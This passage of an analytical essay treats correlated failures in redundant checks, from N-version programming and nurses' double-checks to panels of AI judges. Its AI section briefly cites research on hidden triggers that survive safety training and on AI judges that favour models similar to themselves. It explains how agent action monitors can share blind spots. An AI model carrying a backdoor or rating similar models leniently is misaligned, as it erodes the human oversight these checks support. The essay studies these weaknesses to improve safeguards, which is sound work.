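When Knight and Leveson examined the code, they found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear enough, but the case was easy to miss, and students on opposite sides of the country missed it. The shared failures all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them can't explain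 the result.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. By 1990 the argument had become so heated that Knight and Leveson published a point-by-point answer, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use, and pointed to a later study at UCLA in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs can fail on the same case through quite different faults. The UCLA group had not published the failure data that would show whether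 theirs did. Knight and Leveson also noted that the UCLA group found five more faults when it tested its programs after acceptance, and that these again included an identical pair. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that shared mistakes survive testing better than unusual ones, since the people who write the tests may find the same things difficult.

The reply gives only one side's view, so a separate experiment deserves more weight than any of its rebuttals. A group led by Eckhardt, of NASA, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs were developed using a method closely related to the one at UCLA. The group, which included one of the four critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

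Some of the critics' other points were reasonable. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their courses. Knight and Leveson themselves had said that the result might not extend to other problems. They also had not claimed that N-version programming was useless, although people often cited their paper as if they had. When they combined their 27 programs into groups of three with majority voting, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. As Littlewood and colleagues stress, this is an average, and some groups did considerably worse than some single programs.

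The question is practical again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program written to the same specification. They spend less on programmers, but given Knight and Leveson's result, they have no reason to expect the versions to fail on different inputs.

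### Checks with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result covers teams that work separately but in any way they like. In that situation one measure of difficulty serves for both checks, because they come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, θA and θB, and the average of θA × θB works out as:

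joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two checks together then do better than they would if they failed independently.

In the kitchen, the school could replace the second label reader with the peanut test strip. An unfamiliar word on the packet doesn't affect a chemical test, but some dishes might be hard for the strip, perhaps because another ingredient interferes with it. Suppose these dishes also make up 10% of the peanut dishes, and the strip misses 80% of them and 1% of the rest. On its own, the strip then has the same miss rate as a label reader. The joint miss rate depends on how many of the dishes that are hard for the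 strip are also hard for the remaining label reader.

| Dishes that are hard for the strip | Joint miss rate |
|---|---:|
| The same ones that are hard to read | 6.4% |
| Unrelated to the ones that are hard to read | 0.8% |
| None of the ones that are hard to read | 0.17% |

In the last row, the two checks together let through less than a quarter of what they would if they failed independently. Each check's individual trial results are the same in all three rows.

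A check that uses a different method can be worth adding even if it misses more on its own. For example, a crude strip might miss half of all peanut dishes, regardless of what the label says. Adding it to one label reader would give a joint miss rate of 4.5%, compared with 6.4% for adding a second reader who misses only 8.9%. A manager who compared only their individual miss rates would choose the second reader, the less effective addition.

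It is less clear how well the theory carries over to practice. Littlewood and Miller showed that a pair can fail together less often than if its members were independent, but not that anyone can build such a pair deliberately. If a designer tells two teams to use different programming languages, both may still forget the 180-degree case, because the mistake is about geometry. The designer needs differences that change which cases are hard, and may have to guess what those are.

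Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus, for its A320 family, and Boeing, for the 777, each used more than one type of processor, but only Airbus used diverse software. Boeing decided against it because it would have restricted communication between the software writers and the system engineers, and Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's argument is serious because such a mistake would mislead every version, however differently the teams wrote them.

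### One person checking another

For human checkers, nuclear analysts use the five levels of dependence described earlier, from the 1983 US handbook NUREG/CR-1278. They pick a level by judging how closely two tasks are linked, for example by whether the same people do them and how near they are in time and place. The table gives the equation for each level, where k is again the second person's ordinary miss rate. The worked values are for a very careful second person, who misses only 1% of errors.

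| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Value if k = 1% |
|---|---|---:|
| Zero | k | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 5.95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Even at the level of dependence the handbook calls low, this careful person is six times more likely than usual to miss an error that a colleague has already missed. The equations also show that a better second checker helps little when dependence is high. Replacing someone who misses 10% of errors with someone who misses 1% cuts the conditional miss rate tenfold if there is no dependence, but only from 55% to 50.5% if dependence is high. An organisation whose checkers are highly dependent should change how the two people work before replacing either of them.

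The dependence levels work much like beta factors, but they lack the failure counts that support the better equipment betas. An analyst can still use the equations to see how much the answer changes between low and high dependence. If the stack is acceptable at both, the weak numbers matter less. If it is acceptable only at low dependence, somebody needs to observe people checking real errors, as researchers have done with nurses.

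### How many independent checks a stack is worth

Joint miss rates are hard to compare between stacks whose checks differ in quality. Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, converts them into a count. The number of equivalent independent checks is the number of truly independent checks that would give the joint miss rate observed:

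equivalent independent checks = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the single miss rates (multiply them together and take the square root for two checks, the cube root for three, and so on). The formula finds the power of g that equals the joint miss rate. That power is the number of independent checks, each with a miss rate of g, that would let through the same share of cases. Yang calls this number "multiplication-equivalent layers" and claims no new mathematics for it. Ecologists count species in a similar way, by calculating how many equally common species would give a habitat the same diversity.

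These are the values for the stacks described so far.

| Stack | Each check misses | All miss | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two gas alarms, β = 0.1 | 1% | 0.108% | 1.48 |
| Three gas alarms, β = 0.1 | 1% | 0.100% | 1.50 |
| Two label readers | 8.9% | 6.4% | 1.14 |
| Three label readers | 8.9% | 5.1% | 1.23 |
| Ten label readers | 8.9% | 1.1% | 1.87 |
| Label reader and test strip with no hard dishes in common | 8.9% | 0.17% | 2.64 |

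We can compare stacks by the number of independent checks that would give the same protection. Ten people reading the same label count as fewer than two independent checks, while one reader plus the right kind of test strip counts as more than two. This makes the comparison easy to explain to someone who wouldn't follow an explanation based on covariance.

The formula can mislead when the checks have different miss rates. A stack in which the extra check adds nothing scores 1 only if all the checks are equally good. If one check misses 1% of cases and another misses 25%, including every case the first misses, the joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for the first check alone. The geometric mean of the two miss rates is 5%, so the formula gives 1.54. That is higher than the 1.48 for the two gas alarms, even though the second gas alarm cuts the miss rate ninefold and the second check here adds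 nothing.

The remedy is to work out the lowest value the formula could give and report the two together. The joint miss rate can never be higher than the miss rate of the best check, so the floor is:

floor = ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln(g)

The count is 1 for the gas alarms and 1.54 for the unequal pair. Yang also rescales it so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, which gives the gas alarms 0.48 and the unequal pair 0. The rescaled figure is usually the better guide to whether checks overlap, but the joint miss rate matters most for deciding whether a stack is safe enough. For example, two independent checks that each miss half of all cases have a perfect count of 2, but together they miss a quarter of all cases.

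### When the calculation itself is wrong

All these estimates depend on somebody having chosen the right model and put the right numbers into it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very small calculated risk can be smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. The mistake may lie in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation or in the arithmetic. They were writing about disasters with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, but their formula works for a stack of checks too:

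P(miss) = P(miss | sound) × P(sound) + P(miss | flawed) × P(flawed)

P(miss | sound) is the joint miss rate if the calculation is sound, and P(miss | flawed) is the joint miss rate we would expect if it is flawed.

Say an engineer calculates that a stack lets through one dangerous case in a million. She allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has made a serious mistake, such as overlooking a shared cause, and guesses that in that event the stack would let through 10% of cases. Her overall estimate should be:

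0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000101

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times her calculated figure. Suppose she now adds a check that lowers the calculated figure to one in ten million but would fail along with the others if she has overlooked something. The overall estimate drops by less than 1%.

Her figures of 1 in 1,000 and 10% are rough guesses, so the formula arguably only moves the guesswork to a new place, but leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that the chance of a mistake is zero. Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter at these levels. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA's Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify treating separately written programs as independent when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak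 for engineers to assume it.

The floor applies to what the engineer can justifiably believe about the stack, which may still be as good as she calculated. To lower the floor, she can ask someone to redo the analysis from different assumptions, which reduces the chance that a mistake has gone unnoticed. She could also add a check that would still work if her reasoning about the others were wrong, just as the test strip still works for a school that has trusted labels too much.

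## When the checks are people

A person may check a dish differently if they know somebody has already inspected it, whereas a test strip gives the same reading either way. The teacher may see what the cook has told her to expect, or look less carefully because she knows the cook has looked. Testing the teacher alone would then overstate how much protection she adds to the stack, even if she and the cook share no label, training or equipment. Much of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it, and from laboratory experiments on shared work.

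### Primed and independent checks

A check is primed if the first person tells the second what to expect, and independent if each works out the answer separately before they compare results. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, gives an example. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, tells a colleague that this is five units of insulin, and asks the colleague to check it. This check is primed. It would be independent if the colleague read the prescription, worked out the dose and read the syringe before either of them mentioned a number.

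Priming does little harm when the first nurse is right, as she usually is. But when she is wrong, her colleague has just heard the wrong answer and may see it because she expects to. This raises the conditional miss rate in the cases the second check is there to catch.

Nurses who work separately can still miss the same errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) expects a second nurse to catch most errors that come from one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, but fewer of those caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label.

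Hospitals often ask for independence without explaining it. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do a double-check or why independence mattered. Many staff also prefer to check together. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners favoured a joint check and only a quarter considered independence essential.

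### What nurses did on the wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines, and its policy set out the steps in detail. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the patients' charts to find errors.

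| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

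The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check, after adjusting for differences such as the nurse's experience. A value below 1 means fewer errors with the check. The error rates are high partly because the researchers also counted departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policy, many of which would not harm a patient.

Where the hospital required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between completing it and fewer errors. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because only 231 doses went without a complete check, which left a wide confidence interval, from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps.

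When double-checking was optional, nurses who did it made fewer errors. Priming does not readily explain the contrast with compulsory checks, because nearly all the optional checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may give her colleague a specific concern to investigate, whereas a compulsory check may start without one. This is only one of several possible explanations.

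The study can't prove cause in either direction because nobody assigned the double-checks at random. Nurses more often chose an optional check when they had less than two years' experience, when they were not multitasking and when they were working in the evening. The analysis adjusted for 13 such factors, but not for nurses' conscientiousness or their suspicion that something was wrong. Careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer errors. Selection could also have hidden a real benefit of the required checks. If nurses skipped them mainly on doses that they rightly thought were simple, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway.

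The time and money spent on double-checking are easier to establish. A double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding her. The researchers estimated that the hospital, which gave about 1,800 doses a day, was spending 133 nurse-hours a day on required second checks, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts, at an annual cost of about A$2.7 million. The time varies by setting, and an earlier estimate for a geriatric ward was only 17 hours per 1,000 doses. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article against mandatory double-checking, Westbrook (2026) points out that patients can also wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while one nurse looks for another, who often has to interrupt her own work.

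### A trial with planted errors

Westbrook's group tested independence directly in a randomised simulation trial published in March 2026. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used single checks for some of the work and independent double-checks for the rest, in random order and with randomly allocated sets of medicines. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

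Nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks (95% confidence interval 60.9% to 71.4%) and 77.7% with independent double-checks (72.9% to 81.9%). The adjusted ratio of the two rates was 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21). A second nurse therefore helped, but checking each set of medicines took almost five minutes longer.

A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were independent, a pair would have missed 0.337², or 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, about twice as many. By the formula from the previous section, a pair was worth ln(0.223) / ln(0.337), or about 1.4 equivalent independent checks. Using the adjusted ratio of 1.11 would lower this to about 1.2, and the ends of that ratio's interval give a range from 1.0 to 1.5.

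The gap between 77.7% and 88.6% has at least two possible sources. The nurses may have found the same errors difficult, or they may have tried less hard because somebody else was checking too. Westbrook says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs than when checking alone. If both nurses in a pair found a tenth fewer errors than they would alone, and their misses were independent, together they would have found about 84%. On that assumption, reduced effort would account for about five of the 11 percentage points, and missing the same errors would account for the other six. This division is rough because the trial measured the drop by comparing nurses working alone with nurses going first in a pair, and the second nurse's effort may have fallen by a different amount.

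The average also hides a large difference by experience. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the detection rates, on the assumption that both nurses in a pair are equally experienced.

| Nurses | Single check found | Double-check found | Expected if misses were independent | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 1.4 |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 0.8 |
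| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 1.7 |

Experienced nurses came close to the result expected from independent checks, with an adjusted ratio of 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44). Less experienced nurses showed no detectable gain, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11). Overlap alone cannot push the count below 1, so their count of 0.8 means that either they performed worse together than alone or chance distorted the figures. The interval is wide enough that chance could easily explain it. But reduced effort probably played some part, since these nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when going first in a pair.

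The experience result comes from a secondary analysis, so other hospitals should test it with their own staff before basing a rota on it. The setting also matters because nurses in a simulation know that researchers are studying them, and those who had already found two or three planted errors had good reason to expect more. Most of the nurses told the researchers that independent checks would not be feasible on a busy ward.

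Westbrook's article uses the trial to argue that hospitals should let nurses decide when a second check is warranted. It reports the loafing and the difference by experience, but omits the overall improvement from 66.3% to 77.7%. Someone who read only the article could think that double-checking did worse than single-checking. A fairer reading is that independent double-checks found more errors, though fewer than multiplying the checkers' miss rates would predict, and in conditions that are hard to reproduce on wards.

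### Where the medication studies agree and clash

An earlier randomised trial found larger gains. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder, Watson and their colleagues gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Double-checking raised the detection rate from 9% to 33% for the wrong dose and from 54% to 100% for the wrong vial.

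If two nurses missed errors independently, double-checking would have raised those single-check rates only to about 17% and 79%. The double-checking group did better than that on both errors, which is suspicious. The nurses may have had complementary weaknesses, but a simpler explanation is that the two groups gave different drugs. Hospital policy required two nurses only for insulin, so the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may well take more care over insulin whatever the policy says. The groups were also small, and the odds ratio for the wrong vial had a confidence interval from 1.0 to 408.5.

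That interval helps explain why the same trial is cited on both sides of the argument. ISMP lists it as showing that a double-check was significantly better at catching the wrong vial. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, counts it as a good-quality study that found no significant association.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three reported only how often nurses carried out the checks. Another, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to less than half the odds of an error, but it was observational. No study measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether double-checking works.

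Poor measurement was a large part of the problem. In a trial by Kruse and colleagues (1992) in an Australian geriatric unit, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked. Those counts came from charts and incident reports. In Sydney, observers who watched nurses found 37 errors per 100 doses when an optional double-check wasn't done, more than a hundred times the geriatric unit's rate. The definitions and patients differed, but the geriatric unit must have missed many errors. An insulin trial had a worse flaw, because nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. That would have made double-checking look better even if it prevented no errors.

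PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends double-checking against the review by saying that all seven studies comparing error rates found lower rates with double-checks. The figures from one of the seven, a study of 12 rural hospitals, fit that claim poorly. Nine out of ten errors reached patients despite a double-check, compared with 16 out of 23 with a single check. These numbers are far too small to show that double-checks do harm. But the agreement among the other studies is also weaker evidence if several of them undercounted errors or measured them in a way that favoured double-checking.

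Estimates of how many errors a second check catches vary widely with the task. In two of ISMP's examples, one of them in pharmacy dispensing, independent checks detected 95% of errors. In a simulation, nurses acting as second checkers detected 15% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist did not mention the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the faulty step without noticing that it was wrong.

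The 95% figure from one setting should not be applied to another. ISMP comes close to doing this when it says that a double-check can reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. By the same calculation, one or two of the 29 errors in the resuscitations would have got through.

The trials and the ward studies disagree partly because they tested different things. In simulations, where researchers can see that the second check takes place, two nurses have usually found more errors than one. On the Sydney wards, where nurses had much other work and nearly always primed each other, required checks brought no detectable gain. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors and deaths did not increase. This fits the Sydney result, although a comparison over time can't rule out the effects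 of other changes in the unit. Better evidence may come from an English research programme, described by Halligan (2025), which plans to test a move to single checks in a randomised trial and measure both costs and errors.

### Trying less hard on shared work

Social loafing is reduced individual effort on a task shared with others. The usual explanation is that people work hard on a joint task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. A second checker's effort seldom changes the result if the first checker is good, and nobody can tell afterwards how closely the second checker looked.

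In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the effect in a simulated chemical plant. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, had to order chemicals and change coolant while monitoring an automated system. The system presented 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes, and participants could verify each one by opening two sets of raw data. In half the design, each person monitored the system alone. In the other half, each person had a partner who monitored the same system, and the researchers told them that only the team's performance would count.

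People working alone fully verified an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. People with a partner verified 85 each, about 25% fewer. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If each partner had verified as many diagnoses as the solo participants did, and chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137. Pairs fell short of that because each partner checked less, not because their checks overlapped too much. Their checks overlapped slightly less than chance would predict, since two people who each verify 85 at random would cover only about 119.

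The teams' advantage over solo workers came mostly in the first eight minutes or so, after which the solo workers improved and nearly caught up. A hospital that tried double-checking for one morning could therefore overestimate its benefit. However, the experiment lasted less than an hour. The automated system also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people looked rather than how many faults they found.

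### Inspecting after a reliable robot

A later experiment did measure missed faults. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. One group saw images on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, much as workers in a typical factory receive boards that a machine has inspected. The other group saw the same boards unmarked. The robot marked everything correctly for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

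People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, a miss rate of 15%, while those working after the robot found 3.30, a miss rate of 34%. Both groups searched the same images for the same defects, so the difficulty of the defects the robot missed cannot explain the difference. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects in all, about 5%. Multiplying this by the solo miss rate gives an expected combined miss rate of 0.8% for the robot and human, but the actual rate was about 1.8%.

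Both groups seemed to work equally hard. They did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they spent on it, and both reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible. The researchers had predicted less searching but didn't find it. They suggest that people who followed the robot searched as much but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor could not detect the problem by timing the inspections.

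This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The solo group had spent three-quarters of the session finding unmarked defects, so they also had more practice at the task the final comparison measured. The statistical evidence is modest too. The paper gives a p-value of 0.029, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.07 in a conventional two-sided test. The robot also only pretended to inspect the boards, from behind a partition, so participants may have felt a weaker sense of teamwork than they would with a real colleague.

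*Lean back or lean in?* describes similar behaviour between people in an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made hardly any errors, the second gradually checked less and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone. So improving the first check can make the second one worse.

### Individual feedback

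*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested a possible remedy in two further experiments. Some participants monitored an automated system alone and others with a partner. Among those with partners, one group expected only the team to be evaluated, and the other expected feedback on their individual performance.

Participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. This can happen without any overlap in what people find difficult. Suppose one person working alone finds a share p of the failures, and each member of a pair finds only 0.75p. If their misses are independent, the pair finds:

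1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

This is greater than p only if p is below about 0.89. If people working alone find 66% of failures, a pair that loafs this much finds 75%. But if they find 95% alone, the pair finds only 92%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second checker when the first was already very good. The political scientist Scott Sagan has made a related argument about adding guards at nuclear sites.

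The problem largely disappeared when participants expected individual feedback. They monitored the system and found failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they outperformed individuals. The feedback came only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to produce the improvement.

It is less certain that this would last through years of shifts or that a hospital could deliver it. The experimenters knew about every failure and who had noticed it, while ward staff usually learn of a missed error only if someone finds it later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed attempts to get nurses to follow double-checking rules. They found reports of improvement from continuing feedback, visual reminders and barcode-based audits, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Studies also often count a check as done once a second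 nurse has signed for it, so feedback based on signatures could increase the number of double-checks without making anyone look more closely. To reproduce what worked in the laboratory, a hospital would have to tell nurses which errors they had caught and which they had missed.

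## When the checks are AI models

AI models that never see other checkers' verdicts can avoid the priming and loafing that weaken double-checks by people. But they can still miss the same cases, and adding another model is so easy that an organisation may never ask what it contributes.

### Layered safeguards for AI

AI developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind layer their safeguards mainly because nobody has found one that is good enough alone. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which several standard training methods, even combined, could fail to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

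This is a good argument for having several layers, but a developer can't use it to choose which ones to combine. When Dung and Mai published their paper in October 2025, they knew of no earlier work devoted to whether techniques for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions.

The question also matters for AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as running commands or changing files. One command can delete a company's database, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. In a common arrangement described by Yang, fixed rules search the action for dangerous patterns, one or more AI judges give a verdict on it, and sometimes a person reviews it too. The usual justification for stacking these checks is that their miss rates multiply.

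### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can have a lot in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, lists what they may share:

- Their training data may overlap, since most developers draw on the same public text and code.
- One model may descend from another, if a company adapted it or trained it on the other's output.
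- Their developers may have used similar training methods and judged the results with the same tests.
- Their users may give them the same instructions, tools and sources of information.

Buying the second model from a different vendor addresses only part of this list. In the grid of shared causes, the two models would differ in the supplier row but still overlap in the method and input rows.

Models may also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, as with the peanut packets that list "arachis". An unrelated model may help if two models share errors because one descends from the other, but if the cases are hard for anything that learns from text, a check that works in another way is the better choice.

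### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looks at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If the models chose among the wrong options at random, they would sometimes pick the same one. The table compares how often that would happen by chance with how often it happened on average.

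| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added about 8, much less than the gap between 13% and 42%. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

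Two models that are both wrong can agree more often than random choice would predict, even if they choose independently, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that get it wrong. Two of those models choosing independently would pick the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% if they chose at random. So agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that the models have a common origin. But an error that every model makes is a problem for a stack whatever its cause.

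The figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed, but not how often both fail, which is the joint miss rate. If two models are deciding whether to approve an action, only the joint miss rate matters. The rate of identical wrong answers matters when one model marks another's answers, because the marker will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

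Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Say each is right on 90% of questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If both are instead wrong on 5%, they must both be right on 85%, so they agree on 90%, and their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for the probability each model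 gave to each option.

They then had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models to up to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which had a key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

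Both studies found that better models share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 100 open-weight models, even when they compared only models from different developers. This trend is worrying because people have more reason to rely on AI checkers as models become too capable for people to check.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and a model truly errs on 5%, more than a quarter of the model's apparent errors will be correct answers marked wrong. For a model that truly errs on 40%, the share would be only about 3%. Other good models will be marked wrong for the same correct answers. Repeating the comparison on questions whose answers somebody has verified would therefore be useful.

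### Panels of AI judges

If models share errors, a panel of them should be worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

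The nine judges were individually wrong on about 28% to 35% of the pairs. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

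Kohli's data also show how the nine judges would have performed as a stack instead of a majority vote. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.04. By the formula for equivalent independent checks, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Many of these questions have no clear answer, but that is not the main reason the panel has so few effective votes. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and even on those the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. On a separate set of questions with fixed answers, it had 1.99. Kohli also attributes only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first dataset to shared difficulty. This is weaker evidence, because Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may struggle with different sentences.

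Using judges from different model families made this panel's errors only slightly less correlated. Judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

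*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports less overlap but reaches much the same conclusion. Its ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and they still shared errors when they differed in model family, instructions or training seed. The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

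Verga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that panels of models beat single judges, which seems to contradict this. Kohli's explanation is that they compared their panels with the average judge instead of the best one. That comparison is also useful, because an organisation that doesn't know which judge is best, and has no labelled cases to find out, may do better with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

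In the Colombian benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't help a lawyer much, because nothing shows which model is right on a given question. An organisation with a safety stack can use it by stopping any action that even one judge objects to, but false alarms accumulate with every added judge.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

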